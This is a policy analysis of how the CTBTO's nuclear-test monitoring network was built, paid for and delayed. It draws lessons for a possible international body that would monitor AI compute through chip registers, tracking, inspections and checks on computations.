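A single agreement could need all of these abilities. Baker gives the example of requiring an auditor's approval for large training runs. To enforce that rule, the body would need a list of large clusters, a way to find undeclared runs and a reliable measure of compute. It could probably supply the list years before the other two, so a useful forecast would give a separate date for each ability.

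## What slowed the network down

Judging by the few stations with well-recorded dates, a monitoring station generally took about three years or less to build and certify once the host government and local authorities had agreed. The longest delays in the IMS came before construction, while the Commission was seeking permission, or after it, when the equipment was in place but the station was uncertified.

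### How a station gets built

*The IMS Infrasound Network* (Marty, 2019) describes the standard procedure for setting up a station. The host state first signs a facility agreement and then ratifies it. Ratification can be slow, so hosts have often let work start without it. The host proposes several sites, and the secretariat surveys them and approves the position of every instrument. If the best site lies outside the coordinates in the treaty, the Commission must approve the move.

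A contractor then builds the station and installs the equipment. The Commission usually chooses the contractor through an international tender, according to the CTBTO. The station also needs a link to Vienna, generally by satellite, and a licence from the host state to operate the dish. Testing usually takes another six to twelve months. The secretariat certifies the station once it meets, or in some cases substantially meets, the technical specifications.

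A radionuclide station on the Galápagos Islands went through these steps quickly. Ecuador and the Commission concluded a facility agreement on 24 February 2015 and expected to build this station and an infrasound station that year, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO)* (2018). Both were still only planned in March 2016, according to Global Issues' *CTBTO to Install Two Nuclear Monitoring Stations in Ecuador* (2016). The radionuclide station opened that November, according to CTBTO, 21 months after the agreement. More than half of that time passed before construction started, and construction took about eight months at most.

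An infrasound station in northern Norway took much longer. The plan was to build it near Karasjok, where researchers had set up a seismic array in 1987 to study test-ban monitoring. NORSAR, the Norwegian research foundation that runs the country's stations, worked hard to win local permission, but the municipal board refused it at a final meeting on 14 June 2007 (Fyen 2014). NORSAR then surveyed other sites until 2010 and chose one near Bardufoss, 280 kilometres away. The municipality there agreed, and construction began in the spring of 2013 (Kvaerna 2013, *NORSAR Scientific Report 1-2013*). The station began sending continuous data on 16 October (Kvaerna 2014, *NORSAR Scientific Report 2-2013*), and the Commission certified it in December. Building, testing and certifying the station took about eight months of the six and a half years between the refusal and certification.

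Norway had ratified the treaty in 1999, so national government support was not enough to get a station built on time. The table compares these two stations with three others. The dates for Spitsbergen come from CTBTO's *AS072 Spitsbergen, Norway*, and the starting dates for Argentina and China come from a conference presentation, *The IMS Infrasound Network* (Marty, 2017).

| Station | Period measured | Length | Where much of the time went |
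|---|---|---|---|
| Spitsbergen, Norway (seismic, already existed) | Start of upgrade in 2005 to certification in April 2007 | At most 2⅓ years | Upgrade and testing |
| Galápagos, Ecuador (radionuclide) | Facility agreement in February 2015 to opening in November 2016 | 1¾ years | Preparation before construction |
| Pilcaniyeu, Argentina (infrasound) | Site survey in 2016 to certification in 2019 | About 3 years | Land permits, still under negotiation in mid-2017 |
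| Bardufoss, Norway (infrasound) | Refusal of first site in June 2007 to certification in December 2013 | 6½ years | Finding a new site and getting it ready for construction |
| Kunming, China (infrasound) | Installation in January 2017 to certification in 2025 | About 8 years | Between installation and certification |

### Remote sites and damage

In 2007 the Commission had installed about three-quarters of the stations and planned to reach 90 per cent by 2008. CTBTO's *Seventy-Five Percent of Monitoring Stations installed* (2007) warned that many of the remaining sites were very costly because they were extremely remote or had harsh environments, and that some faced political obstacles. By the end of 2008 only about 82 per cent were in place.

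Difficult engineering did not always take long. At Wake Island in the Pacific, contractors placed six underwater microphones in two groups, one about 100 kilometres north of the island and the other about 100 kilometres south, and ran cables back to shore. They finished in February 2007. Repairing serious damage could take longer than building a station on land. A tsunami in 2010 destroyed the hydroacoustic station on Robinson Crusoe Island, off Chile, and its replacement did not begin sending data to Vienna until March 2014.

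Each infrasound station needs several instruments spread over an area one to four kilometres wide and sheltered from the wind, ideally in dense forest. Small islands rarely have such a site. Marty describes a British station on a windy, treeless island. The Commission has built it and it sends data, but it adds very little to the network's ability to detect explosions. A poor site could therefore make a station less useful without delaying its construction.

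Harsh conditions slowed the network mainly by breaking stations, which forced the Commission to choose between repairing old ones and building new ones. Infrasound certifications fell from between five and eight a year to one or two after 2006. Marty says this happened because the remaining sites were the hardest and because keeping existing stations running had become a competing priority. Part of the slowdown was thus a sensible choice to improve existing stations, and the share of infrasound data reaching Vienna rose from about 83 per cent in 2007 to almost 98 per cent in 2014.

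### Equipment that was not ready

When the treaty opened for signature, only a few research infrasound stations existed. Research had slowed after the 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere. During the negotiations, experts' estimates of how many stations the world needed ran from 20 to 120 before they settled on 60. Developing and approving the first stations took about four years, after which the work went fairly fast. The Commission certified its first infrasound station in 2001 and had certified 37 by 2006.

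Equipment to detect xenon has taken far longer, and eight of the 40 planned systems were still missing at the end of 2025. That year the Commission installed five systems of a newer, more sensitive type.

The specifications caused less delay. The Commission had written the main ones by May 1997 (tables in Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012, in *CTBTO*). For example, they require a seismic station to transmit its data within five minutes, be available at least 98 per cent of the time, and report whether anyone has opened its equipment vault.

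Proving that a station met these standards took longer than writing them. The secretariat was still revising its four-page certification procedure in May 1999, according to the catalogue entry for CTBTO's *Procedures for IMS station certification* (1999). By mid-2001 the Commission had 103 stations that were complete and substantially met the specifications, but it had certified only 12. The requirements for a digital signature on the data and a direct connection to Vienna held many stations back. Even the 1987 array near Karasjok, which Norway and the United States had designed for this kind of monitoring, did not get its certificate until 8 November 2001, according to CTBTO's *Monitoring stations in Norway and Austria certified*.

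The signature requirement delayed certificates more than it delayed data. All infrasound stations could sign their data by 2017, but the Commission had still not finished defining the security procedures for the signatures. Governments could use the data in the meantime. Marty explains that the official measure of data availability was misleading because it excludes unsigned data, so the International Data Centre also calculated a figure that includes them. The delay matters a great deal if the end date is formal acceptance, but little if it is first service.

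### Coordinates, licences and customs

The treaty's Protocol assigns each station a location, but CTBTO reported in 2001 that the list contained incorrect names, misplaced stations and unrealistic sites. The Commission did not agree on a legal procedure for correcting these errors until November 1999, more than two years after work on the stations had begun. Eleven infrasound stations ended up more than 100 kilometres from their treaty locations, two of them about 1,500 kilometres away.

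Each of these moves was a diplomatic matter because the stations' coordinates were fixed, but this was seldom the main obstacle. The Commission approved the move to Bardufoss in June 2009, two years after Karasjok refused and almost four years before construction began.

Obtaining licences for satellite dishes was a widespread problem early on. By mid-2001 the secretariat had licences in 22 countries and was working with governments on licences for another 61 dishes. Even after a host country agreed to a station, the station could stay off the network for months because a telecommunications regulator had not approved the dish.

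The most visible legal gap is in the facility agreements, which exempt the Commission from taxes and customs duties, protect its staff and set out who owns and maintains the equipment. In August 2000 the Commission asked host states to make concluding them a priority, and it had 17 by mid-2001. By the end of 2025, 50 of the 89 host states had signed one and 42 of these agreements were in force, according to CTBTO. The Commission had therefore added fewer than two a year since mid-2001.

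The gap delayed construction less than it might seem. By mid-2001 the Commission had agreements or temporary exchanges of letters covering 291 of the 337 facilities, in 70 host states, and these were enough to let work begin. Indonesia's agreement came into force only in 2025, but CTBTO (2019) already listed all six of its stations as certified. The United States has been reluctant to sign an agreement while the treaty is not in force, yet it hosts 37 certified facilities, more than any other country.

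Missing agreements do more harm once a station needs repairs, because a part held up in customs can keep the station out of action. In 2025 the secretariat delivered 350 shipments to 63 host countries. Marty reports that agreements are now more often a condition for starting work at the last few sites, where the problems are mainly political or legal. The Commission is still signing agreements, including one with Côte d'Ivoire in March 2026 for two stations at Dimbokro (CTBTO, 2026).

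### Governments that stalled or refused

A paper by three research fellows in a CTBTO (2026) collection lists some reasons governments do not want a station or an agreement, drawing partly on a conversation with a CTBTO official. Governments may worry that sensors could reveal military movements or that other states could exploit the data for intelligence. Some lack the trained staff or do not want the cost of upkeep, and others doubt that the treaty has a future.

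Iran's response to the network has been mixed. An Iranian earthquake institute built a primary seismic station near Tehran under contract to the secretariat, and the Commission certified it, according to CTBTO's *Six more IMS stations certified*. Two auxiliary seismic stations are in place, but Iran's infrasound and radionuclide stations have never gone beyond planning. When the Commission built a station in neighbouring Turkmenistan, an Iranian official suggested it was meant to spy on Iran, RFE/RL reported.

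The infrasound network is a good test of how much permission mattered compared with engineering. By June 2017 the Commission had certified 49 of the 60 stations. Work was under way on five of the other 11: two were installed, one was under construction at Australia's Davis base in Antarctica, and two had recently had site surveys. Five more were on hold because of unresolved land, security or political issues, and the last had no host country.

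By the end of 2025 the Commission had certified 54 infrasound stations, among them all five that were moving forward in 2017, but none of the other six. The Antarctic station was certified later than the 2018 date planned in the 2017 presentation. Guadeloupe's station, where the first equipment was installed as early as 2009, needed a new site survey in 2017 and further negotiations over land before it was certified. The Commission needed permission before it could begin work on a site, but once it had permission it could finish even a difficult one, though sometimes years late.

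### What happened in China

China is the clearest case of a government changing its mind. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies reported that China had five certified stations by December 2017, "all built and certified within 2017". If that were true, a country could build a working station from nothing within a year of political approval.

Lassina Zerbo visited China in August 2013, days after becoming head of the secretariat, and Chinese station managers received technical training the following month. On 1 January 2014 the Commission began receiving data from China's main stations, according to Scoop (2014). The stations must already have existed. An arms control award recognized Zerbo for persuading China to let the data go to Vienna, which suggests that permission had been the obstacle.

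Certification took much longer. China's first certificate went to a radionuclide station in Lanzhou on 16 December 2016, according to CTBTO's *First station certified in China* (2016). CTBTO's *Four more IMS stations certified in China* (2017) records four more between September and December 2017: radionuclide stations in Guangzhou and Beijing, and seismic arrays in Hailar and Lanzhou. All five certificates came within twelve months, but the first came almost three years after the data began to flow, and the last almost four.

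This timing supports the political explanation for the years without progress. Five stations of two different kinds, run by several Chinese institutions, are unlikely to have solved separate engineering problems in the same year by chance. But technical work remained after the political decision. Data followed within five months, while certificates took more than three years.

Progress then slowed again, and the Commission certified only one more Chinese station in the next eight years. This was the infrasound station at Kunming, whose equipment had been in place since January 2017. Marty noted that nearby industry was repeatedly causing spikes in its readings, which may explain some of the delay. CTBTO's *Country Profiles* lists four Chinese auxiliary seismic stations as installed but not certified, another infrasound station as under construction and a laboratory as planned. China still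 has no facility agreement, so it got all six of its certificates without one.

### The stations not yet started

At the end of 2025, 20 stations were not in place, and work had not begun on 13 of them. CTBTO groups the stations by type instead of naming them. The fellowship paper names the planned stations, which together with the Chinese station under construction make up the 20.

| Host | Stations not in place | Known circumstances |
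|---|---|---|
| None named | One of each type except hydroacoustic | Apparently intended for India |
| Pakistan | Primary seismic, infrasound | Has not signed the treaty |
| Egypt | Primary seismic, auxiliary seismic | Signed but has not ratified |
| Iran | Infrasound, radionuclide | Infrasound talks on hold in 2017 |
| Central African Republic | Primary seismic, infrasound | Poor security |
| United States | Infrasound | Assigned to Antarctica by the treaty; talks on hold in 2017 |
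| United Kingdom | Radionuclide | Assigned to Antarctica by the treaty |
| China | Infrasound | Under construction, after talks were on hold in 2017 |
| Brazil, Ethiopia, Libya, South Africa | One radionuclide station each | No reason given |
| Nepal | Auxiliary seismic | No reason given |

Comparing the two lists identifies six of the 13 stations with certainty: the four without a host, and the auxiliary seismic stations in Egypt and Nepal. Of the other seven, two are among the three primary seismic stations in the Central African Republic, Egypt and Pakistan. Three are among the four infrasound stations in the Central African Republic, Iran, Pakistan and the United States. The last two are among the six radionuclide stations that have a host.

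In June 1996, India asked for its infrasound station to be removed from the treaty because it disagreed with its terms. The other three stations without hosts were probably India's too. The treaty lists stations alphabetically by country, and each gap falls where India would be. For example, in the list of primary seismic stations that Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory reproduces, number 20 is "to be determined" and comes between Germany and Iran.

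If all four were meant for India, 12 of the 20 missing stations belong to six of the nine states whose ratification the treaty still needs. That is strong evidence for a political cause, but failing to ratify does not by itself prevent construction, since Russia has 32 certified facilities and Israel has three. Unlike Russia and Israel, Pakistan and India never signed, so they are not members of the Commission and have not accepted even its preparatory work. The Commission held its first meeting in Pakistan only in May 2018.

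Poor security delayed the Central African Republic's two stations more than unwillingness did. Zerbo visited the country and confirmed plans to start building both as conditions improved, according to CTBTO, but neither was in place by the end of 2025. CTBTO reported in 2025 that political agreements had brought progress in several states where there had been little or none. It expected more certifications in the coming years, though its forecasts for the last stations have often been too optimistic.

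### Whether a deadline would have made it faster

The Commission has never had a deadline to finish, so its record might be weak evidence of how fast states could build a monitoring system if they were in a hurry.

The years from 1997 to 2001 provide a partial test, because governments initially hoped the treaty would enter into force early, and the network had to be ready when it did. Work on stations around the world began in the second half of 1997. By mid-2001 the secretariat had completed 258 site surveys, enough for 80 per cent of the stations, and 113 stations were under construction or in contract negotiations.

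The results were still modest after almost four years of work in the expectation of an early start. Of the 103 completed stations, 82 were seismic, and many of these had existed before the treaty. The infrasound and radionuclide stations were all new, and the Commission had completed only 19 of the 140, about one in seven.

Hope of early entry into force created less urgency than a real deadline would have, and it faded after the US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Yet certification then sped up, peaking in 2004, when entry into force looked much less likely than it had in 1997. This suggests that surveys, permits, new equipment and inexperience set much of the early pace, though urgency may still have mattered, because work on many of the stations certified at the peak had started earlier. More money might have shortened some of these steps.

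The objection is much stronger from about 2008. The rule that each infrasound station must deliver 98 per cent of its data will apply strictly only after the treaty enters into force, and the Commission's target for 2014 to 2017 was 90 per cent. The Commission needs only 85 per cent of the stations to be sending data before it commissions the infrasound network, a standard it can meet without any of the six missing stations. Host states also lose little by delaying a station while the treaty is not in force. One would expect a slow finish under these conditions even if the remaining stations were easy to build.

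A deadline would probably have shortened the long gaps at sites where the host was willing, such as Guadeloupe, but it would have done little about India, which objected to the treaty itself. The first ten years are therefore a better basis for forecasting how fast an international body can build when most hosts cooperate, because the years since then were mainly spent waiting for the remaining hosts.

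## How the network was paid for and whether money set the pace

Lack of money explains only a small part of the IMS's delays. In its first years the Preparatory Commission collected nearly all its dues but fell far behind its plans for the stations. Late payments by the United States probably held up some stations in the mid-2000s. Money is now a more serious problem for keeping old stations running than for building the last new ones.

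### Who pays

Most of the money comes from assessed contributions, annual dues that the Commission asks each signatory to pay under an agreed scale. The United States has the largest share, 22.3 per cent in 2007, according to Medalia's report for the US Congress, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008).

Some states also give money, equipment or staff. In 2025, gifts from Italy and the European Union helped restore data from two auxiliary seismic stations in Indonesia, according to CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions* (2025). France lent a xenon detector for training, and several governments sent experts to Vienna. Host countries have to run and maintain auxiliary seismic stations themselves, and these make up more than a third of the network. Many are in developing countries, so a gap in a host's budget can stop a station from sending data even when the Commission has enough money.

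States do other work at their own expense. The US Department of Defense maintains the American stations, and DiNanno, in *America Needs to Rethink Its Commitments to the CTBTO*, complains that American taxpayers pay twice, once for their own stations and again for everyone else's. The Commission sometimes deducts the cost of such work from a state's dues. In 2007 it deducted $1.6 million from American dues for services to a seismic station in South Korea and a radionuclide station in Antarctica. The Commission's budget therefore understates the network's cost, and an estimate for an AI monitoring body based only on that budget would be too low.

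### The budget since 1997

The table combines figures from CTBTO's *PTS reviews first year of operations* (1998) with later ones. The last column adjusts them for US consumer price inflation, which is only a rough guide because the CTBTO spends much of its money in euros.

| Year | Budget | In 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $27.7 million | $56 million |
| 1998 | $58.4 million | $115 million |
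| 1999 | $74.7 million | $144 million |
| 2000 | $79.9 million | $149 million |
| 2007 | $114.6 million | $178 million |
| 2015 | About $126 million | About $171 million |
| 2025 | About $145 million | About $145 million |

CTBTO gives the 2025 budget as $139.3 million, but that figure counts each euro as one dollar. The table uses a more realistic $1.10.

The budget almost tripled between 1997 and 2000, partly because the secretariat did not open until March 1997. After inflation, the 2025 budget was slightly smaller than 2000's and almost a fifth smaller than 2007's. Yet the Commission had almost 300 more certified facilities to maintain in 2025 than in 2000.

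### What the planners expected to spend

According to CTBTO, the Commission's verification experts estimated in May 1997 that the remaining investment would be $130–140 million. By December 2007 the Commission had spent $274.9 million and expected the total to reach $328 million. Adjusted for inflation, the original estimate is about $168–181 million in 2007 prices, so the expected total was still nearly twice as high.

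The true overrun was probably larger. The 1997 estimate also covered the International Data Centre, the communications network and preparations for on-site inspections, while the later figures, from Medalia, cover only the IMS. The planners made their estimate before anyone had surveyed most of the sites.

The planners estimated running costs more accurately. They expected operating the system to cost about $50 million a year, or $65 million in 2007 prices, plus $30–40 million for staff. In early 2008 the Commission put the annual cost of operating the stations, the International Data Centre and the communications network at over $70 million. It is unclear how much of that was for staff, but even if none of it was, their non-staff estimate was only slightly too low.

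The planners' figures for running costs and staff add up to $160–181 million a year in 2025 prices. That is more than the Commission's whole budget today, which also covers administration and diplomacy. Cheaper computers and communications may explain some of the difference, but the Commission has also saved money by delaying the replacement of old equipment.

Adjusting the $328 million for inflation puts the network's replacement value at roughly $510 million in 2025 prices. The actual cost of replacing it could well be higher, because the prices of undersea cables and specialised detectors may have risen faster than consumer prices.

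### How the United States fell behind

States paid promptly at first. According to the CTBTO, the Commission had received nearly 94 per cent of the dues for 1997 by March 1998, and 95 per cent of those for 1999 by March 2000. Payment problems began with the American dues for 2002. The Bush administration opposed the treaty but found the monitoring useful, so it asked Congress to fund only the IMS and refused to pay for the Commission's other activities.

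Under the Commission's founding resolution, a state loses its vote if it has not paid in full within 365 days of being asked. From 2003 the United States lost its vote for a few months each year, then got it back by paying off the previous year's balance. But it kept paying too little towards the current year, so its debt grew.

In May 2007 The Washington Times (2007) reported that the Commission had warned it could not complete the network unless the United States paid its arrears, which a spokeswoman put at $38 million. Medalia's breakdown shows that only $14.9 million of this was owed for earlier years, while $23.4 million was for 2007 itself.

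The United States regained its vote that autumn by making two payments totalling $13.5 million. It lost the vote again on 1 January 2008 and recovered it on 25 February by paying $23.8 million. The Commission calculated that the United States still owed almost a full year's dues after that payment.

Losing its vote had little effect on the United States. The Commission had made all its decisions by consensus, and its first meeting of the year was not until June. In May 2007, unpaid dues left 87 states without a vote. Officials worried that others would follow the American example and withhold money, but in 2024 the Commission still collected about 95 per cent of the dues owed in dollars and 93 per cent of those owed in euros.

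American funding later increased. The Obama administration requested $33.0 million for the 2016 fiscal year (Nikitin, 2016, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*). After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, DiNanno put the American contribution at $29 million a year, which still went only to the monitoring system.

Payments then fell again. CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists the United States among 20 states that had paid only part of their 2025 dues by the end of that year. The Commission had collected about 84 per cent of the total, leaving $12.8 million and €9.5 million unpaid. Most of the other 19 states are small contributors, so the United States probably owed much of the unpaid money, although some states had paid nothing.

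A later edition of CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) shows that by 23 August 2026, 95 states had paid that year's dues in full and 27 had paid in part, including China and Russia. The United States was in neither group, so it had paid nothing towards 2026, though it had four months left to pay.

### Replacing old equipment on a frozen budget

In late 2025 the Commission adopted a budget for 2026 and 2027 with no increase, even for inflation. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, the money will buy about 6 per cent less in 2027 than it did in 2025.

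The freeze comes as many stations need new equipment. The Commission has kept major equipment in use beyond its planned life and acknowledges that it cannot continue to do so. In 2023 the secretariat proposed renewing the network in two stages. The first covered 2024 and 2025, and during 2025 governments were still considering options and costs for the second.

The Commission spent $23.5 million from its Capital Investment Fund in 2025. Even if all of that had gone on station equipment, replacing the whole network at that rate would take about 22 years. Computers and many detectors will not last that long, though buildings may.

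Governments provided extra money by giving up their claim to $12.4 million of a $26.1 million cash surplus from 2022 and 2023. They put $9.9 million of it towards keeping the stations working. This helps for a year or two, but renewing the network needs money every year.

### Whether more money would have meant faster construction

The first year is the clearest test of whether money set the pace. The planners wanted 55 site surveys in 1997, along with new equipment for 18 seismic stations and one hydroacoustic station. The Commission had set aside $8.2 million for the network. By March 1998 it had received almost all the dues for 1997 but had finished only four surveys, with three more under way. It evidently had the money for more surveys than it could organise. The secretariat was a year old, had 110 staff, and was still setting itself up.

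Two years later the staff had doubled to 221 and the Commission was still collecting nearly all its dues, yet only 15 per cent of the network met its specifications. A bigger budget might have paid for more staff, but they would still have needed permits, and suppliers had yet to develop some of the equipment.

It is harder to judge whether money set the pace in the mid-2000s. No yearly series for construction spending covers the whole period, but Medalia lists how much the United States provided for the Commission in each fiscal year, which begins the previous October.

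| Year | US funding | Facilities certified |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $16.6 million | 23 |
| 2003 | $18.2 million | 36 |
| 2004 | $18.9 million | 41 |
| 2005 | $18.8 million | 38 |
| 2006 | $14.2 million | 31 |
| 2007 | $13.5 million | 31 |
| 2008 | $23.8 million | 21 |

Until 2007 the two columns rise and fall together, as they would if money set the pace. But certifications sped up during the first three years of American arrears, when many of the stations being certified already had their equipment. Certifications then fell in 2008 even though American funding jumped.

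A delay between payment and certification could explain the drop in 2008, because a station can take up to three years to build and certify. In that case the certification rate should have recovered by about 2010, but it fell to around seven stations a year. American funding may have dipped again in between, since the administration requested only $9.9 million for 2009. But after early 2013 the rate was under three a year, even though the United States was contributing more than in the mid-2000s.

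The debt is also more likely to have delayed the network by months than by years. The 337 facilities cost $328 million, an average of just under $1 million each, so the $14.9 million of old debt would have paid for about 15 of them, or half a year's certifications at the 2007 rate. The Commission told Medalia that the shortfall made it difficult to build more stations and to maintain existing ones properly, which was probably true.

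The Commission also had nearly enough money for construction. At the end of 2007 it expected to need another $53 million to finish, or about two years of spending at its average since 1997 of about $25 million a year. Eighteen years later, 30 facilities were still uncertified. The last sites may have cost much more than the Commission expected, but far more of the delay came from host countries that refused permission or were too dangerous to work in.

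Operating costs competed with construction for money. By early 2008 they took nearly 70 per cent of the budget, and each new station added to them. This supports Marty's explanation that infrasound certifications slowed partly because existing stations needed attention. More money in those years would have let the Commission repair old stations without delaying new ones, so a shortage of money probably held back construction where hosts were willing.

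Lack of money is a weak explanation for the stations that are still missing. At the network's average of about $1.5 million per station in 2025 prices, the 13 stations where work has not begun would cost about $20 million. Remote sites would raise that figure, but the surplus from 2022 and 2023 alone was $26.1 million. The Commission also left $5.3 million of its general budget unspent in 2025. These sums suggest that the Commission could have found the money if the host countries had been ready, though they don't prove that permits held up the spending, since late dues can also produce a surplus.

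### Budgeting for an AI monitoring body

An AI monitoring body's first construction estimate will probably be too low, especially if its planners have not visited the sites. Judging by the IMS, members should be prepared to pay about twice the estimate, after adjusting for inflation. One network can't establish a general rule, but an AI body's planners would have less experience than the IMS planners did.

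Extra construction money would do little good in the first year if the monitoring body had no staff to spend it. Governments could save more time by paying for recruitment and talks with host states before the agreement is signed. They should also begin saving for replacements as soon as the first equipment is installed. Operators replace AI chips every few years, so monitoring devices tied to a particular chip might need replacing much sooner than a seismometer.

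The body would need reserves even if its treaty were in force. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose treaty is in force, was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November 2026. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that this was largely because the United States had not paid, and that the organisation might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. The United Nations has had similar shortages since at least 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform*, and in June 2026 the General Assembly changed its financial rules to ease them temporarily.

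If the AI body split its costs among governments much as the Commission does, a reserve of about a quarter of its annual budget would cover one year without the largest contributor's payment. The AI body's founding agreement should let it keep unspent money for this purpose. The Commission could use a surplus only after governments gave up their claim to it, and they gave up less than half.

Reserves would not be enough if a large payer withheld its dues for several years. For an AI monitoring body, that payer would probably be the United States, which also has many of the AI data centres the body would have to inspect. By withholding dues, it could weaken inspections on its own soil without leaving the agreement or openly refusing entry. Suspending its vote would do little to deter this if the body decided by consensus.

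Members could reduce this risk by capping any one state's share well below 22 per cent, though the others would have to pay more. They could also charge the operators of large AI data centres an inspection fee. The fee should be compulsory and go into a common fund, so that no company could pressure the inspectors by threatening to stop paying.

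## What an AI compute monitoring body would have to build

An AI monitoring body could open a register of AI data centres and start counting chips with existing methods. But it could not yet check what the chips are calculating in a way that rival states would trust, and limits on training depend on that check. The body would need seven parts: the register, a system for tracking chips from factory to site, a way to find undeclared sites, on-site inspections, a way to check computations without exposing secrets, a shared data office and trained staff.

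### Published designs

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civil nuclear sites. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only states that meet the agency's standards could import the most advanced AI chips. The agreement would begin with a unique number for every chip and a central registry. It would then add custody records and random audits, and only later special features inside the chips. Belfield expects that building such institutions may take years or decades.

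The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants states to halt work on superintelligent AI until it is safe to continue. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the size of training runs and track chips to check that members comply. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose combining a global chip register with limits built into the chips, but concede that some of the hardware is not ready.

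All three designs rely on tracking chips, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, breaks the task into four questions. Did the operator train and run its declared models as it claims? Do those models pass the agreed tests? Does the declared work account for all the chips in known AI data centres? Is anyone hiding other chips? Registers, tracking and satellites help mainly with the last question. The first three require some knowledge of what the chips are doing.

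### What the time estimates assume

Scher and Thiergart estimate how long it would take to design and introduce each method. They assume governments want the result as urgently as the United States wanted protection after the 11 September 2001 attacks. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the figures.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Needs research" means it is plausible but has no working prototype. The table lists these ratings beside Scher and Thiergart's estimates for the closest matching methods.

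| Part | Method | Time to build (2024 estimate) | Readiness (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Owners declare their chips and sites | Under 1 year | Near-term |
| Chip tracking | Chips answer timed signals that show where they are | 2–4 years | Near-term in software; secure hardware needs research |
| Undeclared sites | Satellite and infrared images | Under 1 year | Deployable for coarse detection |
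| Inspection | Visits, plus joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves | Under 2 years | Visits deployable now |
| Checking computations | Sensors for power use and network traffic | 1–3 years | Deployable if operators cooperate; near-term if they do not |
| Checking computations | Secure processor beside each chip | 2–5 years | Needs research |
| Checking computations | Re-running parts of the declared work | 1–5 years | Needs research |
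| Data office | Data centre that rival states both trust | 1–6 years | Not rated |
| Staff | Inspectors who review developers' code | 1–2 years | Not rated |

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought a chip register would take less than a year. In April 2026, Ansari still rated it as near-term. These estimates can both be right, because Scher and Thiergart count from when governments commit to the work.

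The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assesses the system as a whole. It concludes that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner.

The forecast's technical assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss, and that better algorithms may quickly raise what a given amount of compute can do. It also assumes that armies and intelligence services use AI for secret work, which treaties may also have to cover. Its political assumption is much more optimistic, since the forecast holds only if the key states want the system.

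The 1997 timetable for the International Data Centre was about right for first service but far too short for formal acceptance, so it is probably safest to read the AI estimates as the time to a first working version.

### Finding the chips

The monitoring body would need a register of where AI chips are, how many each site holds and who owns them. Much of this information already exists, because cloud companies record chip types, hours of use and power draw for billing and maintenance. They have no duty to report it to an international body, and nobody outside the companies can check it. Ansari finds that American, European and British oversight of large-scale AI has relied on compute figures that companies report themselves.

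New chips are much easier to track than those already sold. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves and follow it to its site. In Baker's version, instruments on the production line measure output, guards monitor the factory exits, and inspectors ask each site to show them the chips with randomly chosen numbers. But companies had sold millions of AI chips by 2024 without any central record. The body would have to use declarations, sales records and tips to work out where those chips went.

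Smuggled chips would be missing from such records. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up. At a rough price of $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips.

Chips could also help prove their own location. A server at a known place sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than about 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The weak point is the secret key each chip uses to sign its replies, because anyone who extracted it could impersonate the chip. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their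 keys from a determined state.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) explains that governments can already search for undeclared sites using satellites, infrared images, electricity data, customs records and financial intelligence. None of these methods requires the suspected state's permission. However, a satellite may show a large building with heavy cooling without showing whether it holds AI chips.

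Scher and Thiergart think a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they would rather rely on tracking. They estimate that 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 65 megawatts, and that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same amount of computing would need about 16 megawatts after three years, so sites would become steadily harder to find.

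Baker identifies four countries where the IAEA investigated secret nuclear facilities. In three of them, Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA learned of the facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. An AI monitoring body would probably depend on intelligence agencies too, and its members would have to decide how far to trust tips from a rival.

### Inspecting the sites

Inspectors at a declared AI data centre would count the chips, compare their numbers with the register and look for signs of tampering. They could also compare the site's power use with what its declared chips should draw. This requires access and trained people but no new technology.

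Stricter inspection is further off. Ansari describes a proposed top level of auditing that would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on hardware samples and constant monitoring for deception. Its designers consider it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

An inspector who walks through a hall of servers can count every one, but cannot tell whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

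### Checking computations without exposing secrets

IMS stations work from a distance, and their readings reveal no trade secrets. An AI check may need a device inside the facility, and the evidence of compliance may include the developer's code, training data and model weights, which are its most valuable property. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

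Power use and network traffic reveal the least. Ansari reports that software using these signals has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But the operators in those tests were not trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who were.

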